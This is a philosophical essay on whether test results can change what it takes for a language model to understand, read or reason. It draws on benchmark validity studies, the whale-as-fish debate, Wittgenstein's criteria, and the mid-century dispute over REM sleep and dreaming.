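# Can test results change what it takes for a language model to understand, read or reason?

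## Three ways a test result can bear on a mental-state word

Mental-state words are words such as "understand", "read", "reason" and "believe", which people use of one another and which researchers now also use of computer programs. An ascription is a statement that something has a mental state or ability, such as "the model understands the question". Researchers have run many experiments in response to ascriptions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the experiments have not settled the dispute over these ascriptions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey of researchers in language processing, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Millière and Buckner observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) that well-informed people reach opposite conclusions about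 the same system, often because they mean different things by the word or make different assumptions about which evidence counts.

### Language models and how researchers test them

A language model is an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with a numerical weight on each connection between them. An algorithm sets these weights during training. The network predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This process repeats over millions or billions of examples. Given "To be or not to", a model with enough training will assign a high probability to "be". To write, the model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and starts again from the longer text.

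In this stage, called pretraining, developers train the model on text and code, often trillions of words of it. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. They give it sample requests with good replies, then adjust it towards the kinds of reply that people rank highest. They also train many recent models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from pretraining that predicting tokens is all a model does, a mistake they call the redescription fallacy. The training objective explains how the weights came about, but it doesn't describe everything the finished network computes.

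Tests of language models fall into two broad groups. Behavioural tests measure only a system's output for a given input. Most are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule, but some are finer-grained. In one, researchers give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

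The other group of tests examines a model's internal workings. In the keys example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the network's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, though the network may not use it. So researchers also erase the information and see whether the model's performance changes. In a 2022 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, erasing it damaged the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that takes this approach furthest, by identifying the internal parts and steps that produce a neural network's output.

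### Conditions, evidence and revision

The application conditions of a word are what must be true of a thing for the word to apply to it correctly. They are easy to state for "triangle", but there is no generally accepted list for "understands", and much of the difficulty comes from this. Application conditions differ from the evidence people use to judge whether a word applies. Wittgenstein drew a similar distinction between criteria and symptoms. A doctor who finds no pulse has evidence that a patient is dead, but being dead does not consist in having no pulse, and some people without one revive. A conceptual revision changes a concept's application conditions, not just beliefs about what meets them.

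With these terms in hand, one can separate three effects that a result may have on an ascription:

- A finding: the conditions stay fixed, and the result shows that a thing meets them or does not.
- A change of evidence: the conditions stay fixed, and the result alters which signs people trust as showing that a thing meets them.
- A reason for conceptual revision: the result gives people grounds for changing the conditions.

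The main distinction in this list comes from the philosopher Martin Stokhof (2025), who in *On Travelling Concepts* separates "changing a concept" from "changing our knowledge of what the concept applies to" when discussing new technology. He adds that new instruments sometimes do both, by adding to what people know about a phenomenon until they start to describe it differently. Findings and changes of evidence are both changes in knowledge, but a finding concerns the thing tested, while a change of evidence affects every other thing that people have judged by the same sign. Stokhof holds that the facts never force anyone to revise a concept, because there are always alternatives and somebody has to decide between them. That view is contested, but it explains why the last item on the list is worded as giving a reason and the first as showing something.

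### Whether a whale is a fish

All of this has happened to the word "fish". According to the philosopher John Dupré, in *Are Whales Fish?*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* records a popular use, for any animal that lives exclusively in the water, and a "scientific" one, for cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. If the scientific use is held fixed, an anatomist who opens a whale and finds lungs and warm blood has discovered that it is not a fish. The whale remains a fish if the popular use is held fixed instead, even though the anatomist's description of the carcass could be exactly the same.

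A sailor who uses "fish" in the scientific sense might have to sort animals from the deck of a ship. Gills are hard to see from there, so the sailor goes by fins and a streamlined body. But as Dupré points out, a dolphin looks much more like a tuna than either looks like an eel or a sea horse. Dissecting a dolphin shows that body shape is a less reliable sign of a fish than it seemed, without changing what "fish" means. The sailor then has reason to doubt earlier judgments about animals that nobody has dissected.

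Death is a more serious example. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña (2020), in *On Whales and Fish*, recall that doctors once pronounced people dead who were in cardiac arrest or severe catalepsy and could have revived, and that families promptly buried them. On their account, "dead" meant then what it means now, the irreversible end of the vital functions. Medicine later found better indicators of death, and the old pronouncements were mistakes even when the doctors had followed the best practice of their day.

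When a result fits a word's conditions badly, we may revise the conditions. Dupré notes that some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, and that the lungfish *Protopterus* takes only a tenth of its oxygen from the water through its gills. Under the "scientific" definition, which requires cold blood, such a tuna is not a fish, but hardly anyone would accept that. We could drop cold blood from the conditions, or say that it never was a condition and the dictionary had misdescribed the word. Only the first is a revision, and it can be hard to tell from the outside which has happened.

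The whale is a harder case than the tuna because it lives in the sea but lacks the anatomy of a cod. Those two features usually go together, and when they do, nobody needs to decide which of them "fish" stands for. A New York jury had to decide in 1818, after James Maurice, an inspector of fish oil, demanded his fee on three casks of whale oil and the merchant Samuel Judd refused to pay on the ground that whales are not fish. The naturalist Samuel Latham Mitchill told the court that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury found for the inspector after fifteen minutes. According to Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña, the jurors relied on a common use of "fish" for sea creatures and did not question that whales are mammals.

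Phillips argues in *Cetacean semantics* that the real disagreement was over what "fish oil" meant in the statute, and so over whose use of the words the law had adopted. More facts about whale anatomy would not have settled that. He quotes the philosopher William Whewell, who wrote in 1840 that one must not call the whale a fish when discussing its physiology, but may when discussing the whale fishery, where what matters is that the animal lives in water and that people catch it much as they catch fish.

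Philosophers still disagree about which effect the biology eventually had. On a well-known view associated with the causal theory of reference, scientists discovered what fish had been all along, and earlier speakers were wrong about whales. Joseph Laporte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, replies that scientists often find that an old word could pick out several things, and then refine the word. On his account, "whales are not fish" became true by stipulation. Dupré thinks that whales used to be fish but no longer are, because educated speakers stopped calling them fish. He thinks their reason was poor, since learning that whales are mammals didn't rule out that some mammals are fish. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña suggest that the everyday word may have stayed tied to animals that people eat and trade in, while whales dropped out of that class as commerce and moral attitudes changed.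 So people can agree about the animal and the word's history and still disagree about whether the conditions for applying the word changed.

### A model that fails the reworded exam

In an invented example, a model scores 95% on a reading-comprehension exam. The examiners then reword the questions without changing the passages or the right answers, and the score falls to 50%. Ruth says the model does not understand the passages. Daniel says it does, but only in a narrow and fragile way.

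They may be disagreeing about a fact. Perhaps Daniel suspects that the new wording made the questions ambiguous. Giving both versions to people would test this. If people also drop to 50%, the questions are probably at fault. If they score 95% on both, Daniel's suspicion becomes much less plausible.

Or Daniel may come to agree with Ruth about the model, and both may then question the exam. If a system can score 95% on it without understanding the passages, then a high score is a weak sign of understanding for any model, including those nobody has tried on the reworded version. Daniel and Ruth would then be doubting the exam's construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. The same doubt applies widely, because AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the ability itself, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language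 model evaluations* (2026) notes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. These two shortcomings are connected, because nobody can show that a test measures an ability without first saying what would count as having it.

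Now suppose that Ruth and Daniel agree on all the data. They have read all the answers. People score 95% on both versions. Interpretability researchers have traced the circuit responsible and found that it selects the sentence in the passage that shares the most words with the question. Both Ruth and Daniel can predict how the model will do on the next hundred questions. Ruth still says that the model does not understand, because she thinks understanding a passage requires being able to answer a question about it however the question is worded. Daniel still says that it does, up to a point. He compares it to someone learning a foreign language who can follow the teacher's phrasing but is lost when a stranger says the same thing. He would not say that this person understands nothing. Ruth and Daniel now disagree only about what the application conditions of "understands" are or ought to be.

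Asking each side what result would change its mind is a simple way to tell which sort of dispute it is. If Ruth and Daniel can name such a result, they should run the test that could produce it. If neither can, they will probably agree on any further scores without settling the dispute.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment of this kind. A language model reworded each of nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks five times, and 34 models answered the reworded questions. Scores fell significantly, while the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The paper's main conclusion is about evidence, namely that such benchmarks are a reasonable guide to which of two models is better but overstate how good either is. The sample limits what follows about current systems. Most of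 the models date from 2024 or earlier, and six scored about 24% on the original questions, roughly what guessing among four options would give, so rewording could hardly lower their scores. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually cope better with rewording, though gaps remain, and that extra training on paraphrases brought small models up to the level of larger ones. Ruth would then have to say whether a model that acquired the skill through such training understands, or whether she had wanted something more than the skill.

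A conclusion presented as being about evidence can still depend on a view about what a word means. For *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), researchers tested models on tasks in invented languages, and models that score well on established benchmarks had difficulty with them. One explanation is that the new tasks require a different ability from the one the benchmarks measure. The researchers find this unconvincing because they regard meaning-sensitive abstraction as a necessary part of much of what people call reasoning. They think it more plausible that some of the benchmarks lack construct validity. They may well be right, but their conclusion about the benchmarks depends on a claim about what "reasoning" covers, and that claim did not come from the scores.

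### What the word is for

When people agree on the conditions for applying a word but disagree about whether a model meets them, they need more and better tests, such as ones that use new passages, compare the model with humans, or examine its mechanism. If they treat the disagreement as one about words, they ignore what a failed test shows about the model. When they disagree about the conditions themselves, they need to argue about what people use the word to do. If they rely on tests instead, each side can keep building benchmarks that the other has no reason to accept.

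Results still matter to that argument. A pupil who scores 95% on a comprehension exam can usually also cope when the teacher rephrases a question, so a teacher who says "she understands it" rarely has to decide which of these two abilities the word stands for. In the invented case, the model has one ability without the other, much as the whale has the habitat without the gills. A word that implies both will then mislead people about the model. That is a reason to change how the word is used, but it doesn't determine which change to make. One could reserve "understands" for systems that have both abilities, extend it to those that have either, or give each ability its own name. Some philosophers openly propose changes of this sort. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that work on AI systems may involve engineering more refined categories to supplement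 or replace "belief" and "desire", which are vague in much the way ordinary talk is.

The choice depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants a model to read letters from patients, who will describe the same symptom in many ways, has good reason to side with Ruth. Daniel's use of the word may be enough for an office whose forms never vary. Taylor describes a general position of this kind, the interest-relative view. On this view, different interests produce different classifications, each is legitimate because it serves its interest, and none is objectively best.

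It is a further question whether "understands" allows such latitude. Two words discussed in the whale-oil literature, "fruit" and "dead", illustrate the possibilities. In 1893 the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for the purposes of a tariff, although everyone involved knew that botanists class them as fruits. Both uses are still current, and neither is wrong, so Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña call "fruit" tolerant. They call "dead" strict, because getting it right matters so much that speakers recognise no second use on which the revivable patient really was dead. Ruth and Daniel can each keep their own use of "understands" if the word is tolerant, provided they say which use they mean. If it is strict, at most one of them is right about the model, however convenient the other's use may be.

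## Wittgenstein's criteria and the dispute over dreaming

If "understands" is a strict word, Ruth and Daniel are arguing over a single set of conditions, and some philosophers hold that no experiment could change those conditions. They argue that the conditions are part of what the word means, and that people must know what a word means before they can test whether it applies to something. Most of them take this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge. The idea was tested most thoroughly in a dispute about dreaming. In the 1950s, researchers in Chicago began to use eye movements to tell when sleepers were dreaming, and a former student of Wittgenstein's objected that this would replace the concept of dreaming with a different one.

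### Criteria and symptoms

Wittgenstein explained his distinction in notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, using the example of angina, in the older sense of a throat infection. Suppose doctors use "angina" for an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, and someone asks a doctor how she knows a patient has it. If she answers that she found the bacillus in his blood, she has given the criterion, a ground for applying the word that is part of its meaning. If she answers that his throat is inflamed, she has given a symptom, a sign that experience has shown to go with the bacillus. "Whoever has this bacillus has angina" is then a loose way of stating the definition, while "whoever has an inflamed throat has angina" is a hypothesis that a later case could refute.

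He applied the distinction to toothache as well. People learn the word partly from sufferers' behaviour, such as holding their cheeks. Suppose a red patch turns out to appear on the cheek whenever they do this. Someone who diagnoses toothache from the patch can defend the diagnosis by citing past cases in which the patch and the cheek-holding occurred together. But if asked how she knows that people who hold their cheeks have toothache, she soon runs out of other signs to cite. Wittgenstein thought that her justification then rests on conventions.

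The case against experiments rests on this regress. Researchers validate a new test against an older sign, and perhaps that sign against a still older one, but eventually they must rely on a sign that people accept because of what the word means. A brain scan for toothache would be useless if nobody could tell who had toothache. Likewise, researchers who claim to have found the circuit for understanding in a language model must already have had some way to tell when the model understands.

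Wittgenstein did not think speakers keep criteria and symptoms neatly apart. He said in the same notes that most people could tell you which sign was the criterion only by making an arbitrary decision on the spot. Doctors use the names of diseases without ever deciding which signs are criteria, and he saw no harm in that. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he added that scientific definitions fluctuate, and that scientists will define a phenomenon tomorrow by something they only observe alongside it today.

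Wittgenstein warned against concluding that there are only symptoms. Someone might argue that we learn from experience that it rains when we feel wet and cold, just as we learn that it rains when the barometer falls, since those sensations can deceive us. Wittgenstein replied that when they do, the false appearance is still an appearance of rain, and that this connection rests on a definition. He could therefore allow a criterion and a symptom to change places, as long as some signs fix the meaning at any given time.

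That is a large concession, because an experiment may be what prompts the exchange. Wittgenstein discussed such a case in another dental example. A dentist finds the kind of decay that usually hurts in a tooth that is painless, and calls it "unconscious toothache". A philosopher objects that nobody can have a toothache without feeling it, and the dentist replies that this is a common prejudice, which a new discovery has overturned. Wittgenstein sided with neither. He accepted that the decay was a discovery, but thought that calling it toothache was a new way of talking, which anyone could translate back into the old one. He saw nothing wrong with the new usage unless it made people think they had learned something astonishing about pain.

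Wittgenstein's remarks on thinking machines are brief and support more than one conclusion. In *Philosophical Investigations* he asks whether a machine could think or be in pain, and observes that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine. When an imagined speaker protests that a machine surely cannot think, Wittgenstein denies that this is an empirical statement. He writes that we say something thinks only "of a human being and what is like one", though we also say it of dolls and no doubt of spirits. He then recommends looking at the word "think" as a tool.

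Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes two camps of readers: one finds an argument against artificial intelligence in these passages, and the other finds inspiration for it. In the 1930s Wittgenstein treated talk of thinking machines as a category mistake, like giving a colour to a number, but Penco finds the later remarks more ambivalent. He also reports a reconstruction by the philosopher Casey: we may say "thinks" only of human beings and of what is sufficiently like them; machines are not sufficiently like them; so we may not say it of machines. As Casey pointed out, this rules out thinking machines permanently only if machines could never become sufficiently like us, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that in advance. How much a machine resembles us, and in what respects, is at least partly an empirical question.

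### Bennett and Hacker's argument

The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker built a general argument on these ideas in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They were objecting to neuroscientists who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets things. In their view only a whole animal can do so, and to ascribe these activities to one of its parts is a "mereological fallacy", from the Greek word for part. They held that no experiment could support such an ascription, for a reason that would apply to machines too:

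1. The rules for using a word fix which statements containing it make sense, and a statement must make sense before it can be true or false.
2. An experiment tests whether a statement is true, so it presupposes the concepts in the statement.
3. Therefore no experiment can show that a concept applies where it made no sense to apply it before.

Reaching a conclusion about brains or computers requires the further premise that it currently makes no sense to say that they think.

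The claim about rules is plausible for some statements. For example, nobody needs an experiment to find out whether the number seven is asleep. But Wittgenstein doubted that rules cover every case. He imagined a chair that vanishes when someone goes to fetch it, comes back so that people can touch it, and then vanishes again. We have no rule for whether to call this a chair, and we don't need one to use the word. If the rules neither permit nor forbid a statement, they don't show that it is senseless. Language models may well be such a case. People learned to say "understands" of other people, who also see, move and act, and they never had to decide what to say about something that only writes.

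Bennett and Hacker are right that experiments presuppose concepts. Doctors needed some way to pick out angina patients, presumably by their throats, before anyone could look for a bacillus that those patients shared. But the concept can still change after the experiment. Once the bacillus defines the disease, a doctor can tell a man with a badly inflamed throat that he does not have angina. Bennett and Hacker could answer that the doctors adopted a new definition and that the research only prompted them to. That may be right, but it makes their conclusion weaker than it looked, because results can still affect where a word applies if people agree to let them. This is close to what Stokhof says about revision in general.

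The added claim, that the statement makes no sense at present, is the hardest to defend. In a published debate with Bennett and Hacker, the philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that how people use these words is a factual matter, which a philosopher cannot settle from his own sense of what sounds right. Many competent speakers now ask whether a chatbot has understood their question, and they seem to know what they are asking. They may be wrong to answer yes, but if the answer can be wrong, the question makes sense, and an experiment might provide evidence about it.

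Part of the argument survives. Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to give an old word a technical meaning, but complain that scientists then draw conclusions that follow only from the old meaning. Suppose "the model understands contracts" comes to mean that it scores above 90% on a certain exam. A lawyer who hears that a colleague understands contracts can expect the colleague to notice a clause that defeats the purpose of the deal. She is not entitled to expect this of the model until somebody has checked, as the researchers who studied dreams in the 1950s did in their own case.

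### Waking people up

Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman, physiologists at the University of Chicago, announced in 1953 that sleepers go through periods of rapid eye movement, now called REM sleep. According to Psychiatric News' *’53 REM Discovery Launched Study Of Sleep Disorders, Treatment*, they questioned ten people during 27 of these periods and heard 20 dream reports. They also questioned the same people 23 times while their eyes were still, and 19 of those times heard no dream report.

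William Dement and Kleitman published a larger experiment in 1957. They taped electrodes to the scalp and near the eyes of nine adults, woke them with a bell at various points in the night, and had them speak into a recorder before talking with the experimenter. They counted a report as a dream only if it was coherent and fairly detailed. If someone vaguely sensed having dreamed but could not describe any content, they did not count it as a dream report.

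| | Told a dream | Told no dream |
|---|---|---|
| Woken during rapid eye movements | 152 | 39 |
| Woken at other times | 11 | 149 |

Sleepers reported a dream after about 80% of awakenings from REM sleep and 7% of the others. According to Simply Psychology's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)*, the researchers also wanted to know whether the length of a REM period matched the sleeper's estimate of the dream's length, and whether the direction of the eye movements matched the dream's content. A set of students' revision notes, Study with Mehar's *Dement and Kleitman (1957)*, gives these results. When sleepers were asked whether they had been dreaming for five minutes or fifteen, they were right 88% of the time after five minutes and 78% after fifteen. Longer REM periods also produced longer narratives. One sleeper whose eyes had moved up and down had dreamed of operating a hoist at the bottom of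 a cliff, and another whose eyes had moved from side to side had dreamed of two people throwing tomatoes at each other.

The other 11 dreams were reported after awakenings outside REM sleep. Only six of these came from the 132 awakenings made more than eight minutes after a REM period had ended. Dement and Kleitman concluded that people who reported a dream when woken outside REM sleep were remembering one from an earlier REM period. They were therefore using eye movements to decide when a reported dream had taken place. But Windt (2013) points out in *Reporting dream experience* that they could link dreams to eye movements only because they had trusted sleepers' reports, both of having dreamed and of not having dreamed.

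### Malcolm's objection

The philosopher Norman Malcolm, who had attended Wittgenstein's lectures at Cambridge, attacked this research in *Dreaming* (1959). Malcolm wrote that the criterion of someone's having had a dream is that "upon awaking he tells a dream". He distinguished the dream from the telling. Dearden's thesis on the book, also titled *Dreaming*, explains that Malcolm compared the dream to a sore foot. We recognise the soreness by what a person says and does, but it is not the same thing as the limping and complaining. Malcolm still thought that satisfying the criterion settles whether someone dreamed. On Dearden's reconstruction, anyone who accepts that the criterion is satisfied would contradict himself by adding that there was no dream.

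Malcolm had two main reasons for accepting no other criterion. One was that sleep excludes consciousness, so a man who showed by some movement or word that he was having an experience would also show that he was not sound asleep. The other was that nobody can check a dream report against the dream. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Norman Malcolm (1911–1990)* illustrates this with a man who says he dreamed of a bigfoot running a library desk, and later says it was really a person in a bigfoot suit. Only his own word favours the second version over the first. Malcolm concluded that it makes no sense to speak of misremembering a dream as one might misremember a visit to a library. Ian Hacking's *Norman Malcolm's dreams* (1975) places him in a second generation of verificationists, who no longer held as a general principle that unverifiable statements are meaningless but still applied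 that attitude to individual problems.

Malcolm then turned to Dement and Kleitman. In his view, the everyday concept of dreaming includes no way to measure a dream's length in minutes. If a man dreams that he ran a mile in 3.4 minutes, there is no way to tell whether the stopwatch in the dream was accurate. Dement and Kleitman assumed that the concept already allowed for such measurement and that only better instruments were needed. Malcolm replied that making eye movements the criterion of dreaming would involve "radical conceptual changes". He admitted that people might find it natural to adopt the new convention, but they would then have to learn from someone else, on waking, whether they had dreamed.

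In the table above, there are 11 awakenings in which the sleeper told a dream though the recording showed no rapid eye movements, and 39 in which the recording showed them but the sleeper had no dream to tell. If we judge by whether the sleeper tells a dream, the sleeper had dreamed before each of the 11 awakenings and before none of the 39. If we judge by eye movements, the sleeper was dreaming when the bell rang in each of the 39 and in none of the 11. It is hard to see how the word "dream" could keep its meaning if people switched from one rule to the other.

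But Malcolm's rule fits everyday speech badly. Dearden collects counterexamples, several from the philosopher David Pears. We say that a dog is dreaming when it whines and twitches in its sleep, though it will never tell us a dream. Malcolm called this usage "not quite serious". He accepted that a man who cries out, struggles and wakes in fear has had a nightmare whether or not he can describe it, but he then doubted that the man had been asleep. Someone may also correct himself while telling a dream, and Malcolm's rule gives us no way to decide which version to believe. People seem to go by several signs of dreaming without having ranked them, much as doctors do with diseases in Wittgenstein's account. Dearden suggests that criteria don't govern language in the way that Malcolm, unlike Wittgenstein, supposed.

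### Polio and particle tracks

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replied in "Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'" (1962). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming*, he argued that science updates our concepts without replacing them, and used multiple sclerosis as an example. Neurologists recognise the disease by its symptoms, which resemble those of other diseases. Suppose they come to believe a virus causes it and begin to test for the virus. By Malcolm's reasoning, they would no longer be talking about multiple sclerosis, and Putnam thought we should reject any view with this consequence. He also doubted that Malcolm had found a rule of language. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015), he says a dictionary-maker would notice the connection in meaning between "pediatrician" and "doctor", but not the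 kind Malcolm alleged between dreams and waking impressions.

Putnam made the same argument with a historical case in *Brains and Behavior* (1965). Doctors first recognized polio by its symptoms. After the virus was discovered, they said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had never had polio. A defender of Malcolm could say that "polio" had changed its meaning, from a set of symptoms to an infection. Putnam objected that some doctors had said before the discovery that they believed a virus caused polio. If "polio" then meant the symptoms, they were wrong, because the symptoms sometimes had another cause. He also objected that a doctor who suspected that a patient with every textbook symptom did not have polio would have been contradicting himself. Both were sensible conjectures, and research confirmed them.

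Putnam proposed that the name of a disease means something like "the disease normally responsible for these symptoms". Doctors can use the name before they know the cause, or whether there is only one, and can later discover that someone with the symptoms lacks the disease without changing what the name means. Putnam treated "pain" similarly, as a word for what normally causes people to wince and cry out, rather than for the behavior itself. He called it a cluster concept, one whose use depends on many signs together. On this approach, a dream is whatever normally leads people to wake with a story to tell, and eye movements may help researchers identify it.

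I doubt anyone would still claim that "polio" changed its meaning in 1908, but dreams are not quite like polio.

Putnam himself noted that a man can have severe polio without knowing it, but not severe pain. Dreams fall in between, because people readily accept that they have dreams they don't remember, yet few would accept a doctor's word that the vivid dream they have just described never happened. Comparing dreams to polio also assumes that a single kind of event causes most dream reports, as one virus caused most cases of polio, and in 1965 nobody knew whether that was true.

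Chihara and Fodor (1965), in *Operationalism and ordinary language*, challenged the regress by rejecting the assumption that every good sign must be either a criterion or something that people have observed to go with a criterion. Physicists take a track in a cloud chamber, a vessel of vapour in which droplets form along a particle's path, as evidence that a charged particle has passed through. The track is not part of what "charged particle" means, and nobody first observed the particles in some other way and then noticed that tracks accompany them. Physicists trust the tracks because a theory that includes the particles explains the tracks and much else. Chihara and Fodor held that the "simplicity, plausibility, and predictive adequacy" of the whole explanatory system justifies such an inference.

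The same reasoning applies to the sleep experiments. The hypothesis that people dream during REM sleep explains why their reports cluster there, why longer periods yield longer stories, and why the sleeper who dreamed of flying tomatoes had moved his eyes from side to side. It is also compatible with the exceptions, because no single sign has to settle every case. Sleepers may have forgotten a dream in some of the 39 REM awakenings without a report, and remembered an earlier dream in some of the 11 non-REM awakenings with one. Chihara and Fodor directed their argument at Wittgenstein. They took him to hold a form of logical behaviourism, the doctrine that the meaning of mental words is tied to behaviour. Their argument is stronger against Malcolm, who needed one decisive criterion, than against Wittgenstein, who said that criteria and symptoms fluctuate.

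### Dreams outside REM sleep

Researchers found more and more dreams outside REM sleep, which would have been impossible if they had made REM sleep the definition of dreaming, as Malcolm feared they would. *Dreaming and REM sleep, history and current conceptions* (2018) describes how the discoverers of REM sleep presented it as the brain state that accompanies dreaming, and how numerous experiments in different countries then produced evidence against this view. In 1962 the psychologist David Foulkes asked people he had woken whether anything had been going through their minds, not only whether they had been dreaming. In well over half of the awakenings outside REM sleep, they said something had been.

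The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives later overall figures of 81.9% for awakenings from REM sleep and 43% for awakenings from non-REM sleep. The REM figure is almost the same as Dement and Kleitman's, but the non-REM figure has risen from 7%. Sleepers probably hadn't changed much, but researchers had changed their questions and what they counted as a positive answer. Part of the rise therefore reflects a broader concept, and part reflects a fact about sleep that researchers had missed when they used the narrower one.

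They still disagree about how broadly to define dreaming. Some use the word for any mental activity during sleep, while others reserve it for the immersive experience of being in a scene. A woman who wakes from a train of thought about her tax return has dreamed in the first sense but not the second. Windt mentions an experiment in which more than a third of reports from non-REM sleep were of "white dreams", where people felt they had dreamed but could recall no content. Malcolm's criterion doesn't clearly settle whether these count as dreams, because the sleeper says she dreamed but can't say what she dreamed.

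This history counts against Malcolm's charge that the researchers had swapped one concept for another. When dream reports and eye movements conflicted often enough, researchers gave up the theory about eye movements rather than telling the sleepers they were mistaken. But the history also differs from Putnam's polio case, because researchers still treat dream reports as authoritative. In the polio case, doctors came to let evidence about the virus overrule the symptoms, and they withdrew diagnoses.

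In the 1970s, Dennett questioned dream reports for a different reason from Malcolm's. He suggested that a dream might be a false memory, already composed, that the brain inserts at the moment of waking. Reports alone could not rule this out, since people would wake with the same stories either way. Better evidence came from lucid dreamers, who know during a dream that they are dreaming. Before going to sleep, they agree on a signal, such as looking right, left, right and left again, and they give it from within the dream while instruments record their sleep. Researchers have used these signals to time actions in dreams, some of which take slightly longer than in waking life. Some lucid dreamers have even responded to sounds from the experimenters.

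Malcolm had argued that no sleeping person could communicate, and he could reply that the people in these experiments were not sound asleep. But he would then be refusing to call people asleep who are asleep by the ordinary physiological measures, and he would have to defend that use of the word. The experiments concern an unusual kind of dream, so they show only that some dreams unfold during sleep. Windt concludes that we should trust reports from people woken under good conditions, because the best explanation of those reports is that the people really had experiences while asleep. She treats the report as evidence supported by a theory, whereas Malcolm treated it as the criterion for having dreamed.

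### From sleepers to cats and machines

Once researchers had a physical marker of dreaming, they could look for it in creatures that cannot report dreams. *A Study of the Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Dreaming* (Jouvet and Jouvet, 1963) acknowledged that dreaming can be detected only through a person's brief memory of the dream, and then studied the corresponding stage of sleep in cats. In later experiments, Michel Jouvet damaged the part of the brainstem that keeps a cat's muscles limp during this stage, and the sleeping cats got up, stalked and attacked things that were not there. The argument that cats dream depends on these similarities in brain and behaviour rather than on reports.

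In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam considered how far such a marker can be applied to new cases. He imagined "X-worlders", people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it or admit to it. In ordinary people, a certain pattern of electrical spikes in the brain always accompanies pain, and researchers find the same pattern in X-worlders. Putnam conceded that this would not be enough to show that X-worlders feel pain, because they might differ from us in the respect that matters. But he thought that a well-developed theory could justify the inference. Physicists infer from the lines in sunlight that the sun contains cadmium. Nobody has heated cadmium on the sun to see what light it gives off there, but a large body of tested theory supports the inference.

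Language models differ from the original sleepers much more than cats or X-worlders do. No comparable theory connects the models' internal states with human ones, and their statements cannot serve as evidence the way dream reports did in Chicago. A model that has learned from human writing can produce a convincing account of a dream, or the sentence "I understand", whether or not it dreams or understands, and developers can train it to write the opposite. Researchers who looked for the internal activity that precedes "I understand" might find a good predictor of those words, but they would not yet have a reason to call it a marker of understanding.

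This is a serious obstacle for dreams and pains, because we rely so heavily on what people say about them. But teachers could judge understanding and reasoning without taking the pupil's word long before there were language models. A pupil who says she understands long division but gets every sum wrong does not understand it, and one who gets them all right and can explain the steps probably does, however unsure she feels. It is unclear whether the same performance is equally good evidence when a model gives it.

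Malcolm's question about conflicting signs applies here too. Suppose researchers find a mechanism that is active whenever a model copes with reworded exam questions, and they start calling it "understanding". Sooner or later they will find a model that has the mechanism but answers foolishly, or one that answers well without it. They could then use the mechanism to decide whether the model understands, as doctors use the virus rather than the symptoms to decide whether a patient has polio. Or they could keep judging by the answers and look for a better theory of the mechanism, as sleep researchers did with dream reports.

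## How evidence can change a concept

Doctors went by the polio virus when it conflicted with the symptoms, whereas sleep researchers kept relying on dream reports even when eye movements conflicted with them. Both groups had learned something new, and both had to go on using an old word in one way or another. Philosophers have variously proposed that in such cases evidence changes the concept, reveals what it covered all along, or only gives people a choice about how to use the word.

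### Quine and the clever three-year-old

Anyone who thinks experiments cannot change what it takes for a word to apply probably also thinks that some statements are true by meaning alone. Philosophers call these statements analytic, and the stock example is "all bachelors are unmarried". "There are brick houses on Elm Street" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on what is on Elm Street. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that nobody had drawn a line between analytic and synthetic statements, and that empiricists believed in one as an article of faith.

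Quine's own account starts from how people test their beliefs. A hypothesis yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. When the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the failure does not show which. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already made this point, as Mueller notes in *Putnam versus Quine on Revisability and the Analytic–Synthetic Distinction* (2012). Quine applied it to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic. People usually respond to a surprise by changing a belief close to experience, like the one about Elm Street, but they could change a law of logic. Some had proposed simplifying quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle, which says that either a statement or its negation is true. Quine saw no difference in principle between that and the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's.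 He held that "no statement is immune to revision", and that people can also keep any statement if they change enough of the others.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both believe that whoever can answer questions about a passage understands it. Then they learn that the model answers by matching words. They could drop the belief, keep it and accept that the model understands, or keep it and deny that matching words counts as answering. Quine considers it folly to ask which of these changes the concept and which changes only a belief. He thinks they differ in degree, and that people choose by looking for the simplest system that disturbs their old one least. So evidence can lead people to change the conditions for applying a word, but it never determines the change. Mueller adds that although Duhem's point shows that the choice requires judgment, further evidence may still constrain that judgment.

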